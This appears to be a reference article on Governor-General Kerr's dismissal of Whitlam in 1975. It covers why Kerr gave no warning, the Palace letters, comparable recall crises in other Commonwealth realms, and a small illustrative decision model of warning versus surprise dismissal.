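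Mason answered with a public statement in August 2012. As Hocking quotes it, Mason said he had told Kerr that people might accuse Kerr of being "deceptive" if he gave Whitlam no warning. Hocking writes that Mason was "claiming" to have said this, while Solomon treats it as fact. If Mason's account is accurate, the advice carries particular weight because he did not oppose a dismissal. He agreed that Kerr had the power and helped him prepare to use it, but still thought Kerr should speak to Whitlam first.

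On 22 October Kerr wrote to Charteris, "I am entitled to advise and warn the Prime Minister", but his own reports of his talks with Whitlam do not show him doing so. On 21 October he told Whitlam that the crisis was still political and not yet truly constitutional, which if anything was reassuring. Early in November, Whitlam told him that the only way to get an election for the House was for Kerr to dismiss him. Whitlam asked whether Kerr was willing "to do a Sir Philip Game", after the governor of New South Wales who dismissed the state's premier in 1932. Kerr took this as a warning of the abuse he would face, and wrote that he "made no comment".

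Whitlam had thus given Kerr an obvious opening to say that he was considering that. Solomon believes that the letter of 2 October led Kerr not to take it, because the letter contained "no comfort" about who would remove whom first. Because the Queen would have to act on Whitlam's advice, Solomon argues, Kerr "would inevitably have concluded: no warning for Whitlam". Malcolm Turnbull, a former prime minister, reached the same view in his foreword to Hocking's 2020 book on the letters.

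### The afternoon of 11 November

Kerr had decided to dismiss Whitlam before he consulted Sir Garfield Barwick, the chief justice, who advised him in writing on 10 November that the dismissal would be lawful. He intended to act the next day unless Whitlam and Fraser reached an agreement. They did not, and that morning Kerr and Whitlam confirmed that Whitlam would come to Yarralumla to advise a half-Senate election.

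Hocking reconstructs the next hour in her 2017 article. Fraser left parliament at 12.35 p.m. and waited in a side room at Yarralumla, with his car parked out of sight. Whitlam arrived after one o'clock with his letter recommending the Senate election. Kerr had the dismissal papers face down on his desk and had already signed the one that ended Whitlam's commission. In that document, *Letter to Gough Whitlam from Sir John Kerr dismissing him*, Kerr (1975) cited section 64 of the Constitution as his authority.

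The two men disagreed about what they said next. Kerr reported to the Palace that Whitlam responded to his decision by saying, "I shall have to get in touch with the Palace immediately". By Kerr's account, he answered that this would be useless because Whitlam was no longer prime minister. Whitlam later denied making the remark. In his version, he asked whether Kerr had discussed the matter with the Palace, and Kerr answered that he did not need to. Kerr had some reason to remember the exchange his way, because it would have shown Charteris that the race between dismissal and recall had been real. But he wrote his account within hours, and Whitlam's came out years later.

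On either account, Whitlam had no chance to advise the Queen to recall Kerr, because he had lost the right to advise her before he sat down.

### Whitlam and the Speaker turn to the Palace

Whitlam telephoned the Palace that afternoon and reached Charteris at 4.15 a.m. London time. Charteris described the call in his letter to Kerr of 17 November. Speaking as a private citizen, Whitlam argued that he should become prime minister again and choose his own date for an election, because the Senate had now passed the budget and the House had voted confidence in him. He asked only that Charteris speak to Kerr to find out what was going on.

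Hocking points out that in Kerr's "feared post-dismissal scenario" Whitlam would have contacted the Palace at once to seek Kerr's recall, and that Whitlam "did no such thing". But by then Whitlam could no longer give the Queen binding advice, and he evidently understood this. His restraint on the afternoon of 11 November is therefore weak evidence of what he would have done on the 10th if Kerr had warned him while he was still Prime Minister.

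The House had voted no confidence in Fraser and asked its Speaker, Gordon Scholes, to tell Kerr that Whitlam should be sent for. By Mason's account, Kerr telephoned him that afternoon to discuss how to handle the Speaker. Kerr saw Scholes only after dissolving both houses, when there was no longer a House whose confidence a prime minister could hold. On 12 November Scholes (1975) wrote to the Queen that he was "compelled by events involving yourself through your representative in Australia" and asked her to restore Whitlam to office.

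After Scholes complained to the Queen about Kerr, Charteris consulted Kerr's official secretary, David Smith, about how to respond. He sent Smith the reply with instructions not to deliver it without Kerr's approval, and invited Kerr to point out anything "inappropriate". He also promised to consult Kerr, through Smith, before answering a letter he expected from Whitlam. In the reply to Scholes, he explained that the Australian Constitution placed these powers in the governor-general's hands and that it would not be proper for the Queen to intervene. Kerr thought the reply excellent and had it taken to Scholes on 24 November.

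The Palace's legal position was sound, but in practice neither Whitlam nor the majority of the House could reverse the dismissal before the election. The power to seek Kerr's recall had passed to Fraser, who owed his appointment to Kerr. Fraser told Kerr that if he won the election he would urge Kerr to stay and, if it became relevant, advise the Queen that Kerr should remain in office.

### What a 24-hour warning would have risked

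Kerr defended his silence in the letter of 20 November. He asked himself whether he should have given Whitlam "say twenty-four hours" to choose between calling an election and dismissal, and answered that he "simply could not risk the outcome for the sake of the Monarchy". If Whitlam had used the time to advise the Queen in the strongest terms to remove Kerr, he saw three possible results:

- Kerr would be trying to dismiss Whitlam while Whitlam was trying to dismiss him, which would be "an impossible position for The Queen".
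- The Queen would comply at once. A new governor-general, or a state governor acting as administrator, would then come to the crisis with no experience of it and face "the same implacable Prime Minister".
- The Queen would delay. Kerr would still be there with the same problem, "but impotent or with much more serious decisions to make".

The idea that the Queen would dismiss Kerr as soon as Whitlam advised it is hard to reconcile with what Charteris had told Kerr to expect. The danger was still real, because the Queen accepted that she would eventually have to follow such advice, and nobody could be sure how long the "comings and goings" would last if Whitlam pressed for an answer.

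Kerr's claim that delay would have left him "impotent" seems legally wrong. He would have kept every power of the office until the Queen acted, and earlier in the same letter he had written that he could act directly if necessary. Perhaps he meant that a governor-general who dismissed a prime minister after hearing of his own recall would seem to be saving himself, and that the public might not accept the result. That is a serious political difficulty and a good reason to avoid a contest. But it suggests that warning Whitlam would have threatened the dismissal's legitimacy more than Kerr's ability to carry it out.

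The risk of putting the Queen in an impossible position was therefore the strongest of Kerr's three reasons. It also fits with his decision not to warn the Palace, since he told Charteris that it was better for her "not to know in advance". Charteris agreed, and on 17 November praised him for showing "admirable consideration for Her Majesty's position". But Kerr had been writing to the Palace every few days, had told Charteris that he might have to find a prime minister who would call an election, and had let the Queen's son know that he was considering a dismissal. He spared her from knowing the date and from having to choose, but he did not keep her out of the crisis.

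Kerr could also have warned Whitlam without giving him time to seek his recall. With the signed paper on his desk, he could have asked whether Whitlam would advise an election for the House, and handed him the paper if he refused. Whitlam would have had no chance to advise the Queen before Kerr could act, so fear of recall can explain why Kerr did not give him a day's warning, but not why he did not ask this question. Kerr's answer was that he already knew what Whitlam would say. He wrote that the government's intention to break the Senate's power over money bills was absolutely irreversible and that "the matter was not discussable". He conceded that Whitlam might conceivably have changed his mind, but wrote that the man with the discretion has to decide.

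Kerr's conduct after one o'clock also suggests that he was concerned with the outcome. Once Whitlam had lost his commission he could not have Kerr recalled, so the danger Kerr had described was over. Kerr still appointed Fraser, waited for the Senate to pass supply, signed the budget bills and dissolved parliament, and only then received the Speaker. He was protecting an election for both houses. On 17 November he wrote, "I am sure I had to get the matter to the people".

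The evidence that Kerr was protecting his job is mixed. Wallace calls his position a moral hazard, arguing that he feared for his job and chose a reckless end to the crisis over the slower one Whitlam had proposed. She estimates that he shortened the crisis by three months at most. Yet Kerr expected to lose the job soon if Whitlam won the election. On 17 November he told the Palace that he would probably resign at the same time as he handed Whitlam his commission. A week later he was thinking of making Whitlam ask the Queen to dismiss him, "for the sake of history", and then resigning before she had to act. He was anxious not to appear to admit a mistake, but did not seem determined to stay in office.

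Kerr probably wanted to keep his office, to spare the Queen from having to take a side, and to stop Whitlam from continuing to govern without supply. A recall would have defeated all three aims. The third best explains everything he did, including what he did after the danger of recall had passed.

### How Twomey and Hocking read the letters

Twomey and Hocking agree on most of the facts but disagree about how to interpret the Palace's role. Twomey considers the letters conclusive evidence that the Queen did not know of the dismissal beforehand, because Charteris thanked Kerr for not telling her. She is not much troubled by Kerr's frequent reports. Governors-general usually write three or four times a year, but she says updates every few days are common in a crisis that might draw in the monarch. The letter of 2 October gave Kerr an accurate account of the Queen's duty, including the part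 he would not have wanted to hear. In Twomey's view, Kerr's silence spared the Queen a dispute that a recall would "inevitably" have brought to her. She leaves open whether Kerr should have warned Whitlam.

Hocking holds that Kerr's fear for his position was inseparable from his planning of the dismissal, so the Palace, which knew why he feared recall, could not claim to be unaware of what he was planning. She argues that its response to him showed that it was prepared to thwart the prime minister's advice and had no objection to a dismissal, since it neither discouraged Kerr nor alerted Whitlam. She reports that Kerr took the arrangement as "a Royal green light". She also cites his later remark about recall to Sir Walter Crocker, lieutenant-governor of South Australia, that "I never had any doubt about what the Palace's attitude was".

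Hocking's 2021 article quotes Charteris's promise that the Queen would take a request "most unkindly" but leaves out the end of his sentence, which says that she would have no option but to follow Whitlam's advice. With those words restored, the letter is hard to read as an undertaking to defeat that advice. At most, Charteris was promising that the Queen would be reluctant, and Heseltine's recollection makes that promise more credible.

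Hocking's account is also in tension with Turnbull's, which she quotes with approval. If Kerr believed that the Palace would hold off a recall for him, he had less reason to hide his intentions. He could have warned Whitlam, waited to see whether Whitlam rang London, and dismissed him while the Queen stalled. Turnbull and Solomon explain the secrecy by the opposite belief, that a recall would succeed. The letter may have both comforted and frightened Kerr by showing him that the Queen was on his side but could not save him. But the more it comforted him, the less the fear of recall can explain why he ambushed Whitlam.

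Hocking has a stronger case about the Palace's silence towards Whitlam. Charteris discussed with the governor-general, without the prime minister's knowledge, how the Queen would treat advice that only the prime minister could give. Twomey's defence that Charteris said nothing improper does not remove this imbalance. The OxPol commentary, which finds "a wisp of smoke" rather than a smoking gun, attributes the imbalance partly to the lack of clear rules for private secretaries. It argues that Kerr almost certainly believed he knew where Charteris and the Queen stood.

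Charteris's last letters before the dismissal can be read as advising restraint or as encouraging Kerr to act. On 4 November he agreed with Kerr that the crisis had "not yet crossed the threshold from the political to the constitutional arena", and wrote that Kerr should use the reserve powers only at the very end, when there was demonstrably no other course. Twomey relies on that advice, which is hard to read as a signal to act. The next day Charteris assured Kerr that if he did what the Constitution dictated he could not do the monarchy any avoidable harm, and that "the chances are you will do it good". Hocking regards this as encouragement. Buckingham Palace denied in July 2020 that the Queen or her household played any part in Kerr's decision.

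### The fiftieth anniversary and after

The fiftieth anniversary in November 2025 brought new comment on Kerr's failure to warn Whitlam, and some new documents. Parliament of Australia's *The dismissal* still listed the reserve powers and the role of the Queen among the contested questions. Grattan (2025), in *Grattan on Friday*, recalled that many observers outside the two parties had condemned Kerr for acting too early and, "most damning", for deceiving Whitlam. They did not accept his fear of recall as a justification, though Grattan thinks the fear was probably reasonable.

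Samantha Mostyn, the governor-general, said in an interview that she "would not act in that way". Pearls and Irritations' *A calculated plot, an ambush, a coup* reports her view that the job is to encourage and warn the prime minister and cabinet. Her statement is the clearest sign that the office now regards Kerr's silence as a mistake. She has also committed herself to giving a future prime minister the time that Kerr was afraid to give Whitlam.

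Hocking found the new documents in Canada, among the papers of Jules Léger, its governor-general in 1975, and described them in October 2025 in Pearls and Irritations' *Whitlam dismissal secrets unearthed from the archives of the Canadian governor-general*. Léger met Kerr in London in 1977 and found him preoccupied with defending himself. In a note to the Queen, Léger compared a governor-general who intervenes in politics to a bee, which can sting only once and then dies. When they met again in Ottawa in 1979, Kerr seemed less sure of himself. He told Léger that the Queen and Charteris had approved of the position he had taken.

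Hocking regards this note as the first indication from Kerr himself that the Queen approved of the dismissal. The account is second-hand, though, and Kerr badly wanted it to be true. As Hocking describes it, the note concerns approval after the event and contains no evidence that the Queen agreed to the dismissal beforehand or that anyone had promised to protect Kerr from recall. More may come out, since Hocking says the National Archives still keeps more than a thousand files on the dismissal closed.

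Fraser won the election of December 1975, so the recall that Kerr had feared never came. Charteris and Charles both urged Kerr not to resign, and Charteris wrote that resigning could only look like an admission that he had acted wrongly. According to OxPol, Kerr had at first meant to stay until 1984. By 1977 his public drunkenness had become an embarrassment, but he did not want to go. Léger's papers record that the Queen told him the Palace had intervened to persuade Kerr to leave. Kerr announced his resignation in July 1977 and left office that December.

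## Governors who faced recall in other crises

Kerr gave the fear of recall as his reason for not warning Whitlam. If the office itself creates that fear, other governors who could be removed by the head of government they opposed should have behaved somewhat like him, and better-protected governors should have been more open. Only a handful of cases can test this, mostly from small or newly independent countries, and some concern governors of states or regions, who held similar powers on similar terms. The case closest to Kerr's is Tuvalu in 2013, where a prime minister and a governor-general tried to remove each other within about a day.

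### Tuvalu, 2013

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of fewer than 11,000 people, has a parliament of 15 members. Willy Telavi's government had been in power since late 2010. His finance minister died in December 2012, and opponents accused Telavi of delaying the by-election. The High Court of Tuvalu (2013) ruled on the matter on 24 May, and the by-election took place on 28 June. According to Pacific Media Watch's *TUVALU* (2013), the result shifted the balance in parliament towards the opposition, and Telavi then had no plans to convene parliament. "We only need to hold Parliament if there's something to discuss," he told Radio Australia. Parliament had to meet only once a year, so he could have waited until December.

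The governor-general, Sir Iakoba Italeli, summoned parliament himself by a proclamation dated 3 July. He relied on provisions that let him use his own judgment when it was impracticable to act on the cabinet's advice. Parliament met at the end of July, and the opposition, which now had a majority, planned a motion of no confidence. On 31 July the speaker adjourned the house, saying that a cabinet minister's resignation forced him to. On 1 August Italeli summoned parliament again, for the next day. He also issued a proclamation removing Prime Minister Telavi and appointing the opposition leader, Enele Sopoaga, as caretaker prime minister. At around the same time, Telavi announced that he was removing Italeli.

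Under section 55 of *The Constitution of Tuvalu*, as it stood in 2013, the monarch could remove a governor-general "at any time (with or without cause)" on the prime minister's advice. The prime minister first had to consult the members of parliament in confidence, but did not need their agreement. Telavi's account mentions a cabinet decision but no such consultation. He would have had to consult a parliament where most members wanted him out.

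Other provisions made a recall more dangerous to Italeli than it had been to Kerr. Under section 56, if the office fell vacant and nobody had been appointed to act, the office's functions would pass to the speaker, who had just adjourned parliament before it could vote. Under section 53, a head of state who did not follow binding advice within seven days was treated as having followed it, and the adviser could shorten that period by certifying that the matter was urgent. This limit seems to have covered advice to recall a governor-general, because the monarch was Tuvalu's head of state. If it did, the slow consultation that Charteris had described to Kerr in 1975 could have protected Italeli for a week at most.

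Reports differ on who moved first. In RNZ's *Tensions rise in Tuvalu as parliament meets against PM's wishes* (2013), opposition member Taukelina Finikaso said that Telavi had announced the governor-general's removal before Italeli acted against him. AFP reported that Italeli acted first, ordering Telavi's removal for refusing to allow a debate on the motion, and that Telavi responded by "firing off a letter" to the Queen.

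Telavi told Radio Australia that he had tried to see Italeli and understood from a security message that Italeli had no time for him. He said he then went back to his cabinet, which decided to remove Italeli "because he's no longer in cooperation with the government". According to Pacific Media Watch, news that Italeli had called parliament prompted the decision, and Telavi wrote to the Queen afterwards.

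Finikaso and Telavi were on opposite sides, yet neither describes the attempted recall as a reply to a dismissal, so Telavi probably announced the recall first. AFP may still be right about the letter. A public announcement has no constitutional effect, because a prime minister has to advise the monarch. If Italeli dismissed Telavi between the announcement and the letter, the letter came from a former prime minister and the Queen was free to ignore it. If Telavi sent the letter before he was dismissed, she had advice from a serving prime minister, though one whom most of parliament wanted to remove. None of these reports gives the time he sent the letter.

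There is no record that the Queen acted on the request. A senior source in the governor-general's office told AFP that she had not indicated whether she accepted it, and that "until that confirmation is received, the governor general has not been removed". A week later Pacific Media Watch reported that no confirmation had come and that Italeli was still in his post.

A court ruling and a parliamentary vote decided who governed Tuvalu. On 1 August the attorney-general asked the chief justice, Gordon Ward, for an urgent ruling. Ward declared the same day, in the High Court of Tuvalu's *Parliamentary Rules of Procedure* (2013), that both of Italeli's proclamations summoning parliament were valid. He also held that a vacant seat did not entitle the speaker to refuse a debate and vote on no confidence, although the motion would need eight votes, a majority of all the seats, filled or not. The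 motion against Telavi passed 8–4 on 2 August, according to Rulers' *August 2013*, a chronology of changes of government. Parliament elected Sopoaga by 8–5 on 4 August, and he took office the next day.

Ward had left two of the attorney-general's five requests, which may have concerned the removals, until other parties could be heard. In RNZ's *Legality of new Tuvalu government hinges on court decision* (2013), Finikaso, by then part of the new government, said the attorney-general had asked the court to rule on both removals. He thought events might have made the question irrelevant. RNZ's *Tuvalu's former prime minister stands by recent actions* (2013) reported Telavi's view that the governor-general had no reserve power to dismiss him. His objection was reasonable, because section 52 required the head of state to act on advice unless the constitution provided otherwise.

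Italeli's position was more secure than the legal uncertainty suggests, because he did not need to dismiss Telavi. Once the court had upheld the summons, parliament could remove Telavi by its own vote, and did so within a day. Italeli does not seem to have warned Telavi of the dismissal, and by Telavi's account they did not meet. But Telavi could hardly have been surprised by Italeli's opposition, since Italeli had publicly overridden him a month earlier. Telavi was still prime minister throughout July and could have advised a recall then. It is not clear why he waited.

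### Byng and Game, who answered to London

When Lord Byng refused Mackenzie King an election in June 1926, King could not have him recalled, because British ministers still controlled the office. The two men had argued for days, and Byng had asked King not to make a request he would have to refuse. King urged him to consult the British government, but Byng declined because he thought Canadians should settle the matter in Canada. Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for the dominions, later told Byng privately that he would not have thought it proper to send instructions.

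Byng was as open as a governor could be, but his case is a poor test of whether a secure governor will give a warning. Refusing advice is necessarily open because the governor has to answer the prime minister's request, but a governor who dismisses a prime minister chooses the moment and can keep the decision private until then. Security also did not protect Byng's reputation. King won the election in September, and Byng left Canada at the end of that month. In her 2020 article *The Reserve Powers in Times of Political Crisis*, Twomey notes that people still debate whether he should have refused King's request.

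Sir Philip Game, governor of New South Wales, is a better comparison because he did dismiss a head of government. Like other state governors at the time, he depended on ministers in London for his post, not on Jack Lang, the state's premier. In 1932 the federal parliament passed laws to force New South Wales to pay money it owed, and Lang resisted. According to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Could the 1975 Dismissal happen elsewhere*, Lang withdrew £1 million of state money in cash and kept it at the Sydney Trades Hall, out of federal reach.

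Game moved slowly. Twomey recounts in her 2012 lecture that Game first asked the government's lawyers whether a circular Lang had issued broke the state's audit law. They said it did not, and Game concluded that he had no grounds to act. A month later Lang renewed the circular, which now conflicted with a federal law. This time Lang refused to let Game have legal advice and did not deny that his government was breaking the law. Game warned Lang that he would dismiss him if he persisted, and did so when Lang continued. The opposition leader, Bertram Stevens, won the June election in a landslide.

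Twomey thinks a court probably should have decided whether Lang was acting illegally, but she has some sympathy for Game, given the economic crisis and the threat of serious violence. Game's warning to Lang is the clearest contrast with Kerr, who faced a similar choice and stayed silent. The two cases differ in more than tenure. Lang could have met Game's objection by obeying the law, so the warning had an obvious purpose. Kerr could also have asked for something specific, a House election, but he was sure Whitlam would refuse. Game was probably freer to speak because Lang had no direct way to remove him, but one case cannot show how much that freedom mattered.

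### Prime ministers and premiers whom governors removed first

In April 1953 the governor-general of Pakistan, Ghulam Muhammad, dismissed the prime minister, Khawaja Nazimuddin, who had himself been governor-general until 1951. Twomey's *The Veiled Sceptre* classes what followed as a failed attempt to remove the governor-general. Its index also lists the episode among cases in which a head of government lost the right to advise by losing office. Nazimuddin therefore seems to have tried to have Ghulam Muhammad recalled, though it is less certain how he tried or whether he reached the Queen. The attempt failed, and the dismissal stood.

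In 1962, when Nigeria still shared its monarch with Britain, its Western Region had a longer and stranger dispute, which Twomey describes in detail. The premier, Chief Akintola, lost the support of most of his party and refused to resign. The governor refused his request for an election, and the speaker refused his request to recall parliament to test his majority. The governor then dismissed him, although the house had not voted against him. Akintola said the dismissal was invalid and advised the Queen to remove the governor.

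The Queen and the British government took the view that she could not act on this advice, because a dismissed premier was no longer her responsible adviser. But Nigeria's Supreme Court then held that the governor could not dismiss a premier without a vote of no confidence, which meant Akintola had been premier all along. Meanwhile the federal government had declared a state of emergency, taken over the region and suspended both men. When the emergency ended on 31 December 1962, Akintola returned as premier without an election or a vote in the house. He again advised the Queen to remove the governor, and this time she did.

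Akintola later won two votes of confidence, but the Privy Council in London, then Nigeria's highest court of appeal, reversed the Supreme Court and held that his dismissal had been valid. The Queen had therefore removed the governor for a lawful dismissal, on the advice of a man who, under that ruling, had no right to give it. Akintola's supporters amended the region's constitution retrospectively to undo the ruling's effect.

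Acting first protected the governor only while Akintola was out of office. Kerr would have faced the same danger if Whitlam had won the election of December 1975.

In Fiji in 1987, the Palace went further to support a governor-general than it did anywhere else. After a military coup in May, Sir Penaia Ganilau rejected the coup leader's authority and took executive power himself. The prime minister, Timoci Bavadra, and his ministers were in detention, so the Queen accepted Ganilau as the only legitimate authority. She continued to support him after he dissolved parliament and dismissed all the ministers. After his release, Bavadra travelled to London to see her, but she refused to meet him. The Palace explained that she was acting on the governor-general's advice.

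Ganilau advised the Queen directly, although convention normally prevents a governor-general from advising the monarch. This left a prime minister who had lost office to soldiers unable to put his case to the person who could have recalled Ganilau. After a second coup, Ganilau came to accept that Fiji needed a constitution that reserved the main offices for indigenous Fijians. The Queen then stopped supporting him in public, and her private secretary pressed him to resign, without advice from any responsible minister. When he resigned, she gave up the Fijian crown.

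### Recalls that went through

In 1981 the serving premier of St Kitts sought and obtained the recall of the governor, Sir Probyn Inniss. St Kitts governed itself but was not yet independent, and Inniss was the Queen's representative there. The government passed a bill that substantially raised ministers' salaries, and the High Court found it unconstitutional. While an appeal was pending, the government sent the bill to Inniss for royal assent anyway. He refused to sign it until the courts found it valid, and he also refused the premier's request that he resign. The premier then advised the Queen to withdraw his commission, and she did. Twomey reports that Inniss apparently learned of this when a Royal Navy helicopter landed in his garden and he was handed the notice.

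Inniss had a stronger legal case than Kerr. A court judgment supported him, and he did not want to remove anyone. Twomey observes that ministers in London put the law ahead of a local government's wishes when they considered a bill unconstitutional, but that the Queen seems to have put the advice of her responsible ministers first when she removed Inniss. Some lawyers have suggested that the monarch has a reserve power to refuse advice to recall a governor, but Twomey wrote in 2012 that there was no evidence the Queen had ever used it.

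Governors-general have also lost their posts in other kinds of dispute. Sir Oliver Goonetilleke was governor-general of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, from 1954 to 1962. According to *Reforming Presidentialism* (2023), Ceylon's constitutional order required him to exercise his powers, as far as possible, in line with the conventions that governed the monarch in the United Kingdom. Twomey lists his departure as a removal. It happened under the prime minister Sirimavo Bandaranaike, after a failed coup against her government. He had served eight years, well over the usual five. There is no good evidence that he was about to dismiss her.

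Twomey also lists removals of governors-general in St Lucia in 1981–2, in Tuvalu in 1993 and in St Kitts and Nevis in 2015, where the removal came before a resignation took effect. In Papua New Guinea, the governor-general resigned in 1991. Twenty years later, another was suspended but not recalled while the courts and parliament disagreed about who was prime minister.

Resignations make recalls hard to count. Twomey also lists resignations by governors-general in St Lucia and in Antigua and Barbuda, and she heads her account of how the governor of Grenada left office in 1974 "Removal or resignation". Her lecture describes what British officials called the "Irish solution" after the coups in Sierra Leone in 1967 and Grenada in 1979. An inconvenient governor-general went on leave and then retired. British officers wrote the resignation letter and gave it to the coup leaders, who persuaded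 the governor-general to sign. McNeill's "relinquishing" of his office in 1932 was an early and gentler version. If a government can usually obtain a resignation, the number of formal recalls is a poor measure of how often governors lose their posts because a government wants them gone.

### Governors who held back

In 1987 the governor of Queensland, Sir Walter Campbell, depended on the premier, Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen, to stay in office in a way that Game had never depended on Lang, because the Australia Act had taken effect the year before. In November the National Party replaced Bjelke-Petersen with Mike Ahern as its leader, but Bjelke-Petersen stayed on as premier for several days. Campbell did not dismiss him, and Bjelke-Petersen resigned on 1 December.

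Recall evidently came up in this crisis, because Twomey discusses Campbell and Bjelke-Petersen in the part of *The Veiled Sceptre* on whether the Queen may reject advice to remove a governor. It is not clear that Bjelke-Petersen ever formally advised Campbell's removal. Queensland's rule that a removal required a signed and published document would also have slowed him down. Twomey cites a legal opinion that the National Party obtained on 12 October, seven weeks before Bjelke-Petersen resigned, and a letter that Heseltine, by then the Queen's private secretary, sent to Campbell the following February. Campbell was under less pressure to act than Kerr, since the party was already removing its own leader and the government was not about to run out of money.

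His patience could reflect fear of recall, good judgement or both, and the outcome doesn't show which. A more recent Australian example is easier to interpret. Malcolm Turnbull has written that the governor-general warned him not to expect approval if he asked to suspend parliament's sittings while his government was temporarily in a minority. Turnbull could have advised the Queen to recall the governor-general, but there is no sign that he considered it. A removable governor-general can therefore warn a prime minister and remain in office. The stakes were lower than in 1975, because refusing to suspend parliament would have left Turnbull in office, with parliament free to decide his future.

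Twomey adds that such warnings rarely become public, so there may have been others. The published cases are therefore a misleading sample. A private warning that works leaves no crisis for historians to study, and a governor who considers acting but decides not to risk his post leaves even less evidence. Nobody has a record for Italeli or Ghulam Muhammad comparable to Kerr's letters.

### Has the Crown ever completed a recall during a crisis?

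The Crown has completed recalls while a crisis was still going on, though not in the Pakistan, Australia and Tuvalu cases. The Queen removed Inniss while his dispute with the premier was still before the courts. She removed the governor of Western Nigeria before the Privy Council had decided whether he had acted lawfully. Both were governors, not governors-general, but the Queen's reasoning about whose advice to follow does not seem to have depended on the title.

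There is no well-confirmed case of a monarch recalling a governor-general on the advice of a sitting prime minister whom the governor-general was preparing to dismiss. McNeill and Goonetilleke were both removed on the advice of prime ministers they were not trying to dismiss. Nazimuddin seems to have sought a recall only after losing office, Whitlam never sought one, and Telavi lost office before the Queen is known to have responded.

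A governor-general can take little comfort from this narrower claim, because none of these cases shows the monarch refusing a serving prime minister. Recalls failed when the person asking for them had already lost office or was about to. Kerr worried about what the Queen would do if Whitlam asked while still prime minister, and no confirmed case settles that question. The closest is St Kitts, where the premier got what he wanted. *The Veiled Sceptre* discusses tactical delay as a way of effectively refusing advice, so the monarch might respond slowly, but a governor could not count on that. In 1936, H. V. Evatt asked whether the King would have to act at once if a ministry sought a new governor-general on the eve of an election, or could wait for the result.

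Governors commonly acted before a recall could take effect, as in Pakistan, Western Nigeria and Australia. It is harder to find a parallel for Kerr's concealment, since Italeli had overridden his prime minister in public and the governor of Western Nigeria had already refused his premier an election. Of the governors who dismissed a head of government, only Game is known to have given a clear warning, and he was also the only one whose post did not depend on the man he dismissed. This is consistent with the idea that fear of recall discourages warnings, but it is a single case from a different era, with a different ground for dismissal, and Turnbull's governor-general is a milder counterexample. The cases are too few, and their records too uneven, to estimate how often fear of recall changes what a governor does.

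| Case | Who could have the governor removed | Was the head of government warned? | Who moved first | What the Palace did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1926 (Byng and King) | British ministers | Yes, Byng said he would refuse an election | King asked for an election | No recall | King resigned, then won the election |
| New South Wales, 1932 (Game and Lang) | British ministers | Yes | Game | No recall | Lang's opponent won the election |
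| Pakistan, 1953 (Ghulam Muhammad and Nazimuddin) | Prime minister | Uncertain | Governor-general | No recall | The dismissal stood |
| Ceylon, 1962 (Goonetilleke and Bandaranaike) | Prime minister | No dismissal known to be planned | Prime minister | Removed Goonetilleke | Ceylon had a new governor-general |
| Western Nigeria, 1962 (governor and Akintola) | Premier | Uncertain, but the governor had refused him an election | Governor | Declined Akintola's advice after his dismissal, followed it after his return | Governor removed, though his dismissal of Akintola was later held valid |
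| Australia, 1975 (Kerr and Whitlam) | Prime minister | No | Governor-general | Had told Kerr it would in the end follow Whitlam's advice | Whitlam lost the election |
| St Kitts, 1981 (Inniss and the premier) | Premier | No dismissal planned, but Inniss had openly refused assent | Premier | Removed Inniss | Inniss lost his post |
| Queensland, 1987 (Campbell and Bjelke-Petersen) | Premier | Uncertain | Neither removed the other | No recall | Premier resigned |
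| Tuvalu, 2013 (Italeli and Telavi) | Prime minister, after consulting members of parliament | Apparently not of the dismissal | Disputed, probably Telavi by announcement | No recorded action | Parliament voted Telavi out and Italeli stayed |

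## Why the threat of removal favours acting first and in secret

Kerr had his own reasons for saying nothing to Whitlam, but anyone else in his position would have faced much the same incentives. According to LSJ's *The guardian of the constitution*, a governor-general whose prime minister tried to govern unconstitutionally would probably advise and warn first, and dismiss only a prime minister who persisted. Ken Parish accepts in his Club Troppo post that convention calls for a warning, but thinks Kerr "would have been a mug to pre-warn Whitlam". He sees no reason why the next crisis would go differently.

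### Three meanings of "credible"

People who call a check credible may mean that its holder is able to act, is willing to act, or is expected to act. A governor-general is able to act if a signed dismissal takes effect, and willing if he or she would sign one when the occasion came. The third sense depends on whether the prime minister expects a dismissal and behaves accordingly.

The distinction mattered in the Cold War. The United States had the weapons to fight for Western Europe, but many Europeans and Americans doubted it would risk a nuclear war for it, according to *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes. Stationing American troops in Europe made the promise easier to believe, because a Soviet invasion would have had to kill tens of thousands of them, and the United States could hardly have ignored that.

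The threat of recall barely affects a governor-general's ability to act, because they keep their powers until the recall takes effect. It has more effect on their willingness to act, because a governor-general who moves openly may lose the office before achieving anything and may force the monarch to take a side. It also weakens the prime minister's belief that the governor-general would act, since a prime minister who recommended the appointment and can recommend its end has some reason to expect deference.

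Whitlam did not believe that Kerr would dismiss him in 1975, and there were also procedural reasons to doubt it. Harry Evans, then a young officer of the Senate, bet a colleague that there would be no dismissal, according to a lecture published by the Parliament of Australia. As Twomey explains, a new government would have had to get supply through parliament on the day of the dismissal, before the dissolution, or Kerr would have caused the financial crisis he wanted to avoid. Evans thought this too difficult, and he lost the bet because he understood the procedural risk better than the people taking the decisions did.

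Kerr's dismissal of Whitlam in 1975 succeeded partly because Whitlam did not believe it would happen. Being underestimated helps a governor-general who plans a surprise dismissal, but a power that nobody expects to be used cannot restrain a government beforehand. A governor-general who hopes never to use the power therefore needs the prime minister to take it seriously.

### Warning or surprise: a simple model

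The model below is this reference's illustration, and its numbers are invented. A governor-general has concluded that the government must either change course, for example by calling an election, or leave office. The governor-general can dismiss the prime minister without notice or give a warning first. The values represent how good the governor-general judges each outcome to be.

A surprise dismissal is worth D. After a warning, the government yields with probability q. This is worth S, which is more than D because the dispute goes to the voters without a dismissal. If the government refuses, the prime minister asks for a recall. The recall lands first with probability r, and this outcome is worth 0. Otherwise the governor-general goes ahead with the dismissal, worth D. Either way, the contest has drawn in the monarch, at a cost of c. The expected value of a warning is therefore:

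qS + (1 − q)[(1 − r)D − c]

Subtracting D and collecting terms shows that a warning is better than a surprise when:

q(S − D) > (1 − q)(rD + c)

The left side is the expected gain from the government giving way, and the right side is the expected loss from its refusal to do so, through either a successful recall or damage to the monarch.

Suppose S is 10, D is 6 and q, the chance that the government yields, is 0.3. A surprise is always worth 6. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the recall takes effect first and no harm to the monarch, a warning is worth (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 0.9 × 6) = 6.78.

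| Chance that recall lands first (r) | Cost of drawing in the monarch (c) | Value of a warning | Value of a surprise | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 6.78 | 6 | Warn |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.1 | 6 | Surprise |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5.38 | 6 | Surprise |

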